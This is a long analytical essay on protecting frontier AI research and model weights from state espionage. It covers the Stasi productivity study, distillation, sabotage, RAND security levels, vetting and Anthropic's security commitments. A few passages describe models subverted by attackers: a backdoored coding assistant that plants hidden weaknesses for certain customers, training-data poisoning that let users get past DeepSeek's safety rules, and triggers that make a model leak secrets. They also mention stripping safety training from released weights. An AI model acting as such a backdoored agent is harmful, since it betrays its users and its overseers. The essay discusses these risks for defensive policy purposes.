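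Gilli and Gilli argue that stolen plans are not enough to copy a modern fighter. A fighter contains so many interacting parts that very small faults can ruin it, and the plans don't show an imitator how to find those faults. In War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, a rate that would put nearly 30,000 defects in a program of five million lines. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), they conclude that China would still have to go through a long and expensive process of trial and error.

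The comparison with fighter aircraft works badly for weights, because a copied model performs exactly as well as the original on suitable hardware. It works better for the system that produces the model, which includes the data, the training software and thousands of chips that must run together for weeks. Even there, Chinese developers have caught up faster than the comparison would suggest. The RAND team notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several tests, although DeepSeek apparently used about a tenth of the computing power and budget for training. Whether or not theft contributed, the result shows that a capable follower in AI can stay close behind the leader.

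### What East German spying was worth

The archives of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, provide the best evidence of what stealing usually achieves, which case studies of bombs and aircraft cannot show. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch kept a database of what its informants in the West supplied, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a 2017 working paper by Glitz and Meyersson, uses 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989, about 26 a day. Many of the informants were middle-ranking engineers.

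Each item carried keywords, which the two economists used to assign it to one or more industries. They then compared each industry's productivity in East and West, measuring how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital. They tested whether the gap later narrowed more in industries that had received more stolen information. They allowed for each industry's own research and for how far behind it had started.

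The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, which would make spying look more useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tested for this by repeating the analysis using only informants who were already in place at the start, and again using the sudden loss of informants as a natural experiment. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the original analysis. They also found that the stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, as one would expect if only East Germany received it.

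*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that, without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. For instance, if East German productivity was 50 per cent of the West German level with the spying, it would have been about 43 per cent without it.

The size of this effect is less certain than its existence. The 2017 working paper put the average gap in 1989 at 189 per cent and estimated that it would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger without spying, a much smaller change than in the final article. But the two versions agree closely on the effect on an individual industry. An increase of one standard deviation in stolen information (roughly the step from an average industry to a heavily targeted one) narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points in the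 working paper and 7.3 in the final article, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022). The two versions therefore probably differ in how they turn the industry results into a total for the whole economy.

Three of the detailed findings apply to AI. A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, so an agency can collect a great deal of worthless material and still gain from spying. Industries that were already close to the Western level gained the most, which suggests that Chinese AI developers, who are also close to it, would make better use of stolen research than a typical East German factory did. Spying also tended to displace East Germany's own research, so a state that steals heavily may become worse at inventing.

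In electronics, the 2017 paper estimates that spying kept the gap to 416 per cent, when it would otherwise have reached 562. That was a substantial benefit, but East Germany remained far behind. The effects in the study look much more like the harm a company fears from a foreign competitor, which builds up over years, than like the sudden leap that Wentworth's second condition requires.

### AI agents and the remaining work

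When Wentworth wrote his essay in 2022, people had to do almost all the work of turning an idea into a system. AI agents now do much of the coding and experimentation at leading laboratories. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) mentions that Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025.

The task that matters most to a thief is reproducing somebody else's research. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests how well AI agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. The best agent earned 21 per cent of the available marks. On a smaller set of papers, human specialists reached about 41 per cent after 48 hours of work. Those agents are now several generations old, so their scores are best read as a lower limit on what a thief could expect from agents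 today. A thief might also have the original code, which would make the task much easier.

AI agents shorten some parts of the work more than others. Suppose a stolen idea once needed six months of engineering and three months of large training runs. If agents cut the engineering time by three-quarters, the total falls from nine months to four and a half. Even faster agents could save at most another month and a half, because the training runs would still take three months. Writing code quickly also does not make a theory useful if the theory is wrong or requires a new kind of experiment.

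Using AI agents to run experiments changes what a spy can steal. Much of what people learn from running experiments stays in their heads, but when AI agents run them, the laboratory may keep a log of every command, result and failed attempt. A spy who copied those logs could obtain a good deal of knowledge that used to go unrecorded, and could have another AI agent read them. No public case shows a state doing this, but the possibility follows from the way laboratories now work.

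If agents halve the time a foreign laboratory needs to exploit a stolen insight, they may also halve the time it would have taken to discover the insight itself. In the earlier example, discovery would then take four and a half months instead of nine, and exploitation three instead of six, so the theft would gain the laboratory six weeks instead of three months. But if the whole field is moving twice as fast, it makes as much progress in those six weeks as it used to make in three months. The advantage from stealing an insight grows only if agents are better at implementing known ideas than at finding new ones. That was clearly true in 2025, but it has become less clear as AI has begun to solve famous research problems.

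### Too few chips to use what they steal

Chips limit Chinese AI developers much as uranium limited the Soviet bomb project. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies got round this partly by renting computing power from data centres abroad. According to a November note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented computing power abroad.

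Ashortage of chips makes some stolen research less useful and some more useful. Model weights keep most of their value for an agency that wants to run only a few copies, but a training recipe that only works with a huge number of chips loses value. A technique that saves computing power becomes more valuable. If a Chinese laboratory has a tenth of an American rival's computing power, a stolen technique that triples efficiency would raise it to the equivalent of three-tenths. That would be a large gain, but the laboratory would still be well behind unless its rival had failed to use its own technique.

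So chip limits make some insights harder to put into practice and give a state more reason to steal others. East Germany similarly came to rely more on industrial spying as Western governments tightened their embargo on advanced technology.

### What a state can get without spying

A theft does harm only to the extent that it gives a state something it couldn't get by other means. States can already read published papers, hire experienced people and download free models. They can also benefit from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Distillation doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights.

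In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described this practice in a joint advisory that accused six Chinese AI developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid behind intermediaries to get round regional restrictions and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money.

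The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it significantly reduced the time and money they needed, but give no figures for either. The advisory also dates DeepSeek's campaign for its V3 and R1 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, among the American models involved. Several others on the list came out after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions.

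Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States that July. The American agencies accept that it is a legitimate research method, but object to the scale and the deception. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

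Distillation is cheap, however much it contributes. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $75,000. An OC4 operation can cost up to $10 million and might fail to steal the weights. A state whose companies can learn so much by querying a model has less reason to steal its weights.

Distillation reduces what a theft would add. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would be nine months behind the American leader on its own and five months behind with distillation. Stealing the leader's weights would then gain it five months instead of nine. These figures are invented, but any estimate of the harm from theft should start from what the thief could have had without stealing.

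Distillation copies a model's behaviour, usually imperfectly, and does not reveal how the developer trained it. It also requires access to the model, and leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. To get those, a state has to steal the weights or wait. The agencies want American companies to detect distillation and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect it. If that works and the new chip rule takes effect, Chinese developers will lose two of their cheapest ways to keep up, and stealing the weights of unreleased models will become more attractive.

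Distillation also can't recover unpublished theory, because querying a model won't extract a theorist's notes if the model wasn't trained on them. But a state can usually read the published papers of that theorist and the rest of the field, so stolen notes add only what those papers leave out.

### Damaging a model instead of copying it

A state may also break into an AI company for reasons other than using its research. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI vastly better than people at almost everything. They warn that the rival might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate everyone else.

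Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rivals' advanced AI projects, starting with espionage because an attacker has to know what to target. A state could then use insiders or hackers to tamper covertly with a model's weights or training data, so that training produces a disappointing result. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so a company might mistake the damage for bad luck. If covert tampering was not enough, the state could openly attack data centres or their power supplies, first with cyberattacks and eventually with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter states from racing to build advanced AI, much as nuclear weapons deterred the superpowers from attacking each other. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

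No state is publicly known to have sabotaged the training of an AI model. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and is widely thought to have been American and Israeli work. Banerjee and Aarne considered sabotage of AI unlikely at the capability level of the time, because AI was not yet essential to making weapons and they saw no urgent race between the United States and China to build AGI. They expected the risk to grow as those conditions changed.

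Banerjee and Aarne worry more about what they call subversion, in which an attacker secretly changes a model so that it serves the attacker. A subverted coding assistant might write software with hidden weaknesses, but only for certain customers. A more capable model might pursue the attacker's aims in all its work, although Banerjee and Aarne thought current models could not do this. Simple versions of subversion are already possible. In 2025 an independent security researcher planted text in public code collections that DeepSeek used for training, and the resulting model had a weakness that let users get past its safety rules.

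Wentworth's argument does not account for either kind of attack. His second condition concerns what an adversary could build with stolen research, but a saboteur does not need to build anything, so neither the theory-practice gap nor the adversary's shortage of chips or engineers offers protection. If anything, a state too far behind to use what it steals has the most to gain from slowing the leader down. The expected-loss formula would need another term inside the brackets for the harm from disruption, and that term could be larger than the others for a company close to building a decisive system.

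For most theorists the new term is close to zero, because they have no model to damage. The exception is a group that develops ways to detect tampering with models. Its work may not make AI more capable, so it would fail Wentworth's second condition. But a state that had hidden something in a rival's model would want to know how the rival planned to look for it.

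## What protection against a state requires and costs

A group that wants to keep a state out of its research has to pay for guards and software and give up some speed and openness. These losses of speed and openness are part of cost(L) in the expected-loss formula, and their size depends on how people would have to work at each security level.

### One question at five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with an imaginary AI company where one team has a training recipe that needs far less computing power than its rivals use. Dr Chen, who works on another team, helps choose the training data for future models and needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data.

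If the company keeps nothing separate, Dr Chen asks a colleague for the recipe, and he pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. She saves a copy on her laptop. A spy can now get the recipe from the laptop or from any of those employees' accounts. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its messages and requires a second proof of identity at login. But Dr Chen, or anyone who steals an employee's login, can still read all of the other team's files.

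ISL2 adds the rule that people see only what their work requires. Dr Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The head sends a summary of how the recipe responds to different data but leaves out the recipe. No software enforces the rule, so it depends on managers' judgement. The company also encrypts every device that stores its research, manages phones and laptops centrally so that it can wipe lost ones, and forbids staff to send sensitive ideas by text or personal email. Dr Chen attends some security training, but her daily work hardly changes.

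Dr Chen starts to notice the security at ISL3, where the company sets up formal compartments with codewords. The recipe belongs to ALPINE and her work to SUMMIT. When somebody in ALPINE writes the summary, a monitoring system logs its transfer to SUMMIT and raises an alert because nothing has passed between these compartments before. Dr Chen can't use her own laptop for research, plug in a memory stick or leave notes on her desk. Software limits what she can copy or capture from her screen and flags departures from her usual behaviour.

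These measures would have hindered Linwei Ding at Google. Restrictions on copying text and on outside storage might not have stopped him, but he would have had to find another method, and copying more than a thousand documents would have given the monitoring software many chances to detect him.

At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request. The company puts a hidden mark in Dr Chen's copy of the summary so that it can trace a leak to her, and the operating system tracks any document she derives from it. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still cannot read ALPINE's files. The most sensitive work runs on networks with no connection to the internet. The secure area has no Wi-Fi, Dr Chen leaves her phone outside it, and guards may search her bag on her way out. Some rooms are soundproof or block radio signals.

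The restrictions also affect her private life. She needs approval to travel abroad, has to report relationships that might expose her to pressure, and submits papers and blog posts for review. She can work remotely only from a few approved sites. She also has to take holidays, partly so that whoever covers for her might notice any wrongdoing.

At ISL5, Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who can't see technical material. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and the company moves it on a removable drive with two people required to be present. Dr Chen needs a government clearance or an equivalent, can't do any of this work from home, and may have to live on or beside the site. The RAND team doesn't estimate how long she waits for her answer, but a question that once took a minute to answer could easily take days.

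In return, a spy who recruits Dr Chen gets only what SUMMIT knows. Suppose a company divides a secret among four compartments and a state has a 30 per cent chance of getting into each. The state's chance of success is less than 1 per cent if it needs all four parts, but 76 per cent if any one part is useful on its own. Compartments therefore protect a long training pipeline much better than a compact idea that nobody can usefully divide, such as the one behind the transformer.

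### Secrets short enough to overhear

Model weights are large, which helps the defender. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies, proposes keeping the weights in sealed-off enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to copy out a two-terabyte model. But a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would get through the same connection in less than a tenth of a second, and a researcher could simply remember it.

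This difference explains most of the six methods that the RAND team added for stealing insights. The other 38 of its 44 methods come from the earlier report on weights. A spy can watch or listen from outside the building, hide a device inside it, or read a screen over somebody's shoulder. A former employee can take an idea to a new job, perhaps without realising that it was secret. The most technical of the six is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights when given a certain trigger.

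The remaining method is elicitation, in which a spy draws out information through apparently innocent conversation. At a conference dinner, for example, someone might ask a researcher which approaches to a problem have failed. Researchers are used to such questions, and an honest answer may save a competitor months of work. Firewalls can't prevent this kind of leak. The RAND team counts employees who let things slip in conversations and talks among the major risks to insights.

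The experts also thought that even amateurs could use several of the methods, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Such mistakes include leaving passwords where others can find them, configuring systems badly, and falling for deceptive messages. Almost any attacker, including ordinary criminals, will try to exploit them, so the measures at ISL1 and ISL2 are worth having whether or not a state is interested. They are also cheap for what they achieve. Even a research group that expects spies gains little from a shielded room if attackers can still log in through its old accounts.

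### Where the experts disagreed

Twenty experts contributed to RAND's insight levels, ten at the May 2025 workshop and ten separately. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

Most of the 20 worked in security. Only one was listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was therefore much better placed to judge how a spy might get in than how badly a measure would disrupt research.

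The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels, about the value of compartments and about the danger from insiders, but they disagreed about physical protection. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals were necessary or worth the money. Most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against a state. Each side may be generalising from the attacks it knows. In the public cases of spying on AI research, the attackers used email and stolen passwords, which supports the cybersecurity experts' view. But the public cases might leave out conversations recorded through a window, because victims are unlikely to notice the recording.

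The experts also disagreed about whether protecting a given organisation's secrets was worth the lost productivity. Both sides generally accepted that stopping a state would require strong security, and that this would greatly reduce productivity. The RAND team takes no position on that disagreement, or on which insights an organisation should keep secret.

Experts also disagree about what would stop a state. In RAND's 2024 study of model-weight security, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a company could accept every SL5 restriction and still have its model stolen.

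### How well vetting finds spies

Companies usually check a new employee's criminal record and previous jobs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is far too little for people with access to valuable models, because these checks reveal nothing about debts, foreign intelligence contacts or other ways to put pressure on someone. They may not even establish who the person is. North Korean operatives have obtained remote jobs at American companies with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures.

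An investigation for a government clearance goes much further, into a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental health treatment, and sometimes includes a lie-detector test. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version with five grades of staff. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and investigators would interview people in the top two grades and their referees. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest grade and every 13 months for the highest. But a company can't consult an intelligence agency's files, and their draft calls private vetting "inherently limited". It suggests that companies may need the government's help to reach SL5.

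Government vetting has also failed. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years while working for the FBI. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for about 16 years as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and passed a lie-detector test during that time. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) lists both, along with Edward Snowden, among insiders who misused access the government had granted them.

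Such cases cannot give a success rate, because the record omits spies who were deterred by vetting and spies who were never caught. The cases do support the warning in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch.

A check at the time of hiring also misses people who change later. Gekker and colleagues cite Ding as a reason for stricter vetting, but he began copying files about three years after Google hired him. An investigation before he was hired could have found a plan only if he already had one. Repeated checks and monitoring during his employment had a better chance of catching him.

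Limiting access to a secret may protect it more than better vetting would. Suppose that one in a thousand employees would pass secrets to a foreign agency. If 1,000 people can reach a secret, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would pass it on. Vetting that removed half of the people willing to do so would lower the chance to 39 per cent. Restricting the secret to 50 people, with no better vetting, would lower it to 5 per cent. However, the other 950 people could no longer use or improve the technique.

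Strict vetting also makes hiring harder. Many AI researchers at American companies grew up abroad and have relatives there, so a search for foreign contacts will flag a lot of honest people. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argues that American companies can protect sensitive technology without barring foreign staff. Companies in other industries have long done this with technology control plans, which set out how they manage foreign employees' access to restricted technology. Such plans might work at ISL3 or ISL4, but ISL5 limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many of the researchers a company most wants. Others would refuse the travel rules or the living quarters.

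Vetting programmes also have a newer gap, because most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, while AI models can now access internal files and act on them. Writing about government agencies, Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models for harmful behaviour and monitoring them as agencies monitor cleared staff. In a company with compartments, a coding assistant that can search all the code might also show Dr Chen part of the ALPINE recipe without anybody intending it.

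ISL4 therefore bans coding assistants that run on another company's servers. A leading AI developer can use its own model instead, but a small group that relies on commercial models to write its code would have to use whatever it could run itself, and would work considerably more slowly.

### Measuring what secrecy costs

No published study measures how much research an AI company loses at each security level. The closest evidence comes from the Second World War, when the American patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 of those filed. The inventions ranged from radar to synthetic materials. Inventors who disclosed theirs risked prison, a fine and the loss of their patent rights. The government lifted nearly all the orders together at the end of 1945.

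Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this programme to study how secrecy affected later research. The secret inventions were more important than average, so comparing them with open ones would be misleading. Gross instead compared secret patents filed early in the war, which stayed hidden for years, with those filed near the end, which were secret for less time (NBER, *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*). Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which summarises an earlier version of the study. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions probably never appeared.

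Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Large firms suffered less. But the secrecy worked, in that new technical terms from the hidden patents rarely appeared in print before the war ended.

These results transfer only partly to AI. The wartime orders could stop a firm from selling its own invention, whereas an AI company can use a secret technique in its products straight away, so in that respect the study overstates the harm to the company. On the other hand, it measures only the effect of hiding ideas from outsiders. Compartments also hide ideas from colleagues, and AI researchers often need to combine results from several teams.

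If security slows research a lot, a company can lose more of its lead to the slowdown than it saves by preventing theft. Suppose that strict measures slow research by 15 per cent, or nearly eight weeks a year, and reduce the yearly chance of a serious theft from 60 to 20 per cent. If a theft would move a rival forward by three months, the measures save the company about five weeks of its lead on average, which is less than the eight it loses. They would break even if a theft moved the rival forward by about 20 weeks. These figures are invented, but a company that cares only about staying ahead has to make a similar calculation. A company that fears a thief could cause a catastrophe can't measure that harm in weeks, and may rightly accept a much greater slowdown.

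### Safety researchers locked out

Safety research may suffer more than other research. Much of it consists of testing methods, such as a new kind of safety training or a system for catching a model that misbehaves, on the most capable model available. A spy could recruit anyone who can run these experiments, and any result that leaves the secure network could carry secrets with it. A company that tightens security will therefore want fewer people experimenting on its best models, and will make them wait longer for approval.

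Under the draft SL5 standard, interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, would have to take place within the enclaves because it needs direct access to the weights. The draft forbids interactive coding there and requires all code to pass testing and be digitally signed before it runs. A researcher who now looks at a result, changes a line and tries again within a minute would have to go through that process for every change. Other experiments could run more freely on the wider secure network.

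Outsiders would also find it harder to check a company's claims that a model is safe. Under the draft, anyone without the highest grade of clearance needs a constant escort in the secure rooms. An independent evaluator could accept the escort or spend months getting cleared, but might then be unable to publish the evidence. Academics would get neither an escort nor clearance, so they would have to take the company's word. A company could also use publication reviews and traceable documents to identify an employee who had exposed a genuine danger. RAND's benchmark includes protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards, but that protection covers reports made through approved channels.

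A dangerous model still needs strong security, because its safety training is of little use if a thief can copy the weights and remove it. But security restricts access to the model, which safety researchers need, and a company that plans only for security may end up protecting a model nobody understands well enough to trust. It could avoid some of this problem by clearing safety researchers and outside evaluators for access before it needs them.

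### What has to start years ahead

Companies can introduce most ISL2 measures quickly. Gekker and colleagues estimate that an AI company could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with its own money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies. Several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, but the estimates are judgements, since no AI company has reached SL5.

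Secure buildings, trusted staff and protected equipment take the longest to put in place. The buildings need special construction and official approval. Vetting staff requires investigators, rules and managers who know how to run a clearance system. Chipmakers have to design some protections into a chip before they manufacture it, including ones that keep a model encrypted until it is inside the processor. A company that asks for these protections after the chip is finished has to wait for a later generation.

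A company can build its own soundproof room, but it has no legal power to conduct a government background investigation and no counterintelligence service to warn it about a particular visitor. Government hackers can also test its defences with methods that private testers don't have. The government may have to provide some of the money too, because a company pays the full price of SL5 while much of the benefit goes to everyone who would be harmed if a hostile state had the model. Even a well-run company will therefore tend to buy too little security.

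Thiergart and colleagues want leading American companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Five years from the July 2026 estimate is 2031. The task force is mainly concerned about a company close to fully automating AI research, and its draft says OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that on the present path SL5 will probably arrive after AI research has passed that point.

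The task force proposes that a company prepare for SL5 before imposing its restrictions. The company would start on the buildings, chips and vetting system now but let its researchers keep working much as before, aiming to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding it needed to. If it never needed to, it would have wasted a lot of money but little research time. A company that waited for proof that a state was after its work would save the money, but would then have to rely for years on the security it already had.

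## What frontier AI developers are expected to withstand

Waiting for proof that spies are interested is most dangerous for the companies that build the leading models. Intelligence agencies already know about these companies, and a thief could use their models' weights almost immediately, so they come closer than any other AI research group to meeting both of Wentworth's conditions. Several of them have published plans for protecting their models. Anthropic's plan is the most explicit about attackers, and in it Anthropic does not promise to stop a state that specifically targets the company.

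### The case for locking down the laboratories

In 2022 Anthropic's security team consisted of two people working part-time. One of them, Jeffrey Ladish, wrote that year with AI governance researcher Lennart Heim about protecting AI companies from states. By February 2024, when Ladish gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he had left and the team had grown to a few dozen people. He guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, and argued that they needed SL5 because he expected the most capable states to make attacking them a priority.

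A state that believes AI will decide wars or economic rivalries can become a threat to frontier AI companies, even if that belief is wrong. Its officials can read the same arguments that persuaded many of the companies' employees.

Ladish worried most about what a thief would do with a powerful model. His research group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. A developer can't prevent this once somebody else has the weights. Some developers also plan to use models they don't fully trust for useful work while watching them closely. Ladish thought that a government under enough pressure to steal such a model would be unlikely to take the same care.

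Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case more urgently in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, would do China little good. His concern was the theft of a model, a few years away, that could do AI research by itself. He argued that companies had to start protecting both their weights and their insights long before that model existed.

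Companies need to start protecting both insights and weights early, but for different reasons. They work out the techniques for a decisive model years before they finish it, so a spy who copies those techniques today will still have them when the model is built. The weights don't exist yet, but protecting them will take new hardware and differently designed data centres, which also take years to develop. A company that puts off both tasks may have already lost its insights by the time the model is ready. It must also either run the model without adequate protection for the weights or stop and risk losing its lead.

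Aschenbrenner's worst case was the theft of a model that can automate AI research, just before its owner puts it to full use. Even a country well behind could then use copies of the model to try to develop a better one. The model would also help the thief put everything else it had stolen into practice.

Like the RAND team, he estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so two years of secret advances are worth roughly as much as having ten times as many chips. He thought American export controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked insights could cancel out the controls' effect.

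His historical example is a measurement of graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor and, after a furious argument, reluctantly kept the result secret. In Germany a few months later, Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong and concluded that graphite was useless. The Germans had no published figure to correct him and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Some historians think the mistake mattered less, because German army scientists suspected impurities in the graphite but thought that purifying it would cost too much.

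Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. No such theft had become public when that period ended in June 2026, though one could have gone undetected. He wanted companies to guard, among other techniques, a new use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model trained this way, in September 2024 and disclosed little about the training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published its method. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek obtained the method by spying. If its engineers worked it out themselves, perfect security at OpenAI would have protected a lead of months, rather than the years Aschenbrenner expected.

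He also thought that security at AI companies was little better than at an ordinary start-up. *Security* was less harsh, and estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Nevo and colleagues designed the SL scale partly so that developers and policymakers could discuss security in the same terms. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use it in their safety frameworks, which are public documents explaining how they will handle dangerous models.

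### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It planned a set of protections, called ASL-3, for models that could help people cause a catastrophe. The protections were meant to make theft by non-state attackers unlikely and theft by states expensive.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy already excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with similar resources. But the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. Later that month it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to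 Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

The most detailed list of exclusions is in the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. ASL-3 is there to stop most criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Three groups are out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider;
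- about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws;
- sophisticated insiders, which includes anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

The third exclusion covers the employees an intelligence agency would most like to recruit, and their access alone puts them in it. The whole promise is close to SL3 on RAND's scale. Anthropic says it stops there because defending against such attackers would take more investment in security than it has yet achieved.

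An excluded attacker still has to get past the defences. Anthropic lists ten notable controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. These would slow a state down too, but the exclusion means Anthropic does not claim they would be enough to stop one.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of attack, and said no leading developer could stop them. The company expected the problem to grow because it was adding computing sites run by providers with uneven security, and because models were improving faster than defences. It also expected that blocking distillation and checking customers more strictly would make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

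### What Anthropic recommends to everyone else

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It said of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

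The recommended security is far stronger than ASL-3. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, calls for protection roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. For the second kind of model, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that stealing the weights would not make even a group backed by a leading state much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

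Anthropic considers the research threshold met if AI doubles the pace of progress, or if the company expects it to. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Under its own recommendation, Anthropic should now have roughly SL4 security, but the latest protections it has publicly described do not cover the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

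Even SL4 may fall short of the recommendation's aim. RAND designed it to stop a leading state's standard operations, but a model that speeds up AI research might well become one of that state's highest priorities. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a LessWrong essay about what AI safety will require, argues for at least SL5 once AI multiplies AI research output by more than five. AI could reach Anthropic's threshold sooner, so the two positions may differ partly over timing.

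Some of the company's promises depend on its competitors. If it had a clear lead with a highly capable model, it would delay development until it could show that it had contained the risk. If all its competitors could show that they had contained the risk, it would delay until it could too. Neither promise applies in a close race in which some companies have weak security, which is when a thief has the most companies to steal from.

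In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the British research organisation GovAI judged it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. GovAI welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

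Anthropic is also working on protection against the best-resourced attackers, in what it calls a moonshot project. It set out to build a small prototype of its research systems on networks cut off from the outside world, to learn how much this isolation would reduce productivity. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September, to free people for more immediate improvements. Early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

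By October it had built the prototype and begun using some of the necessary controls, but had done little on physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. It aims to improve its security broadly by 1 July 2027. The company could therefore have such models several months before it has the better defences, and its target does not commit it to reaching SL5.

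### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

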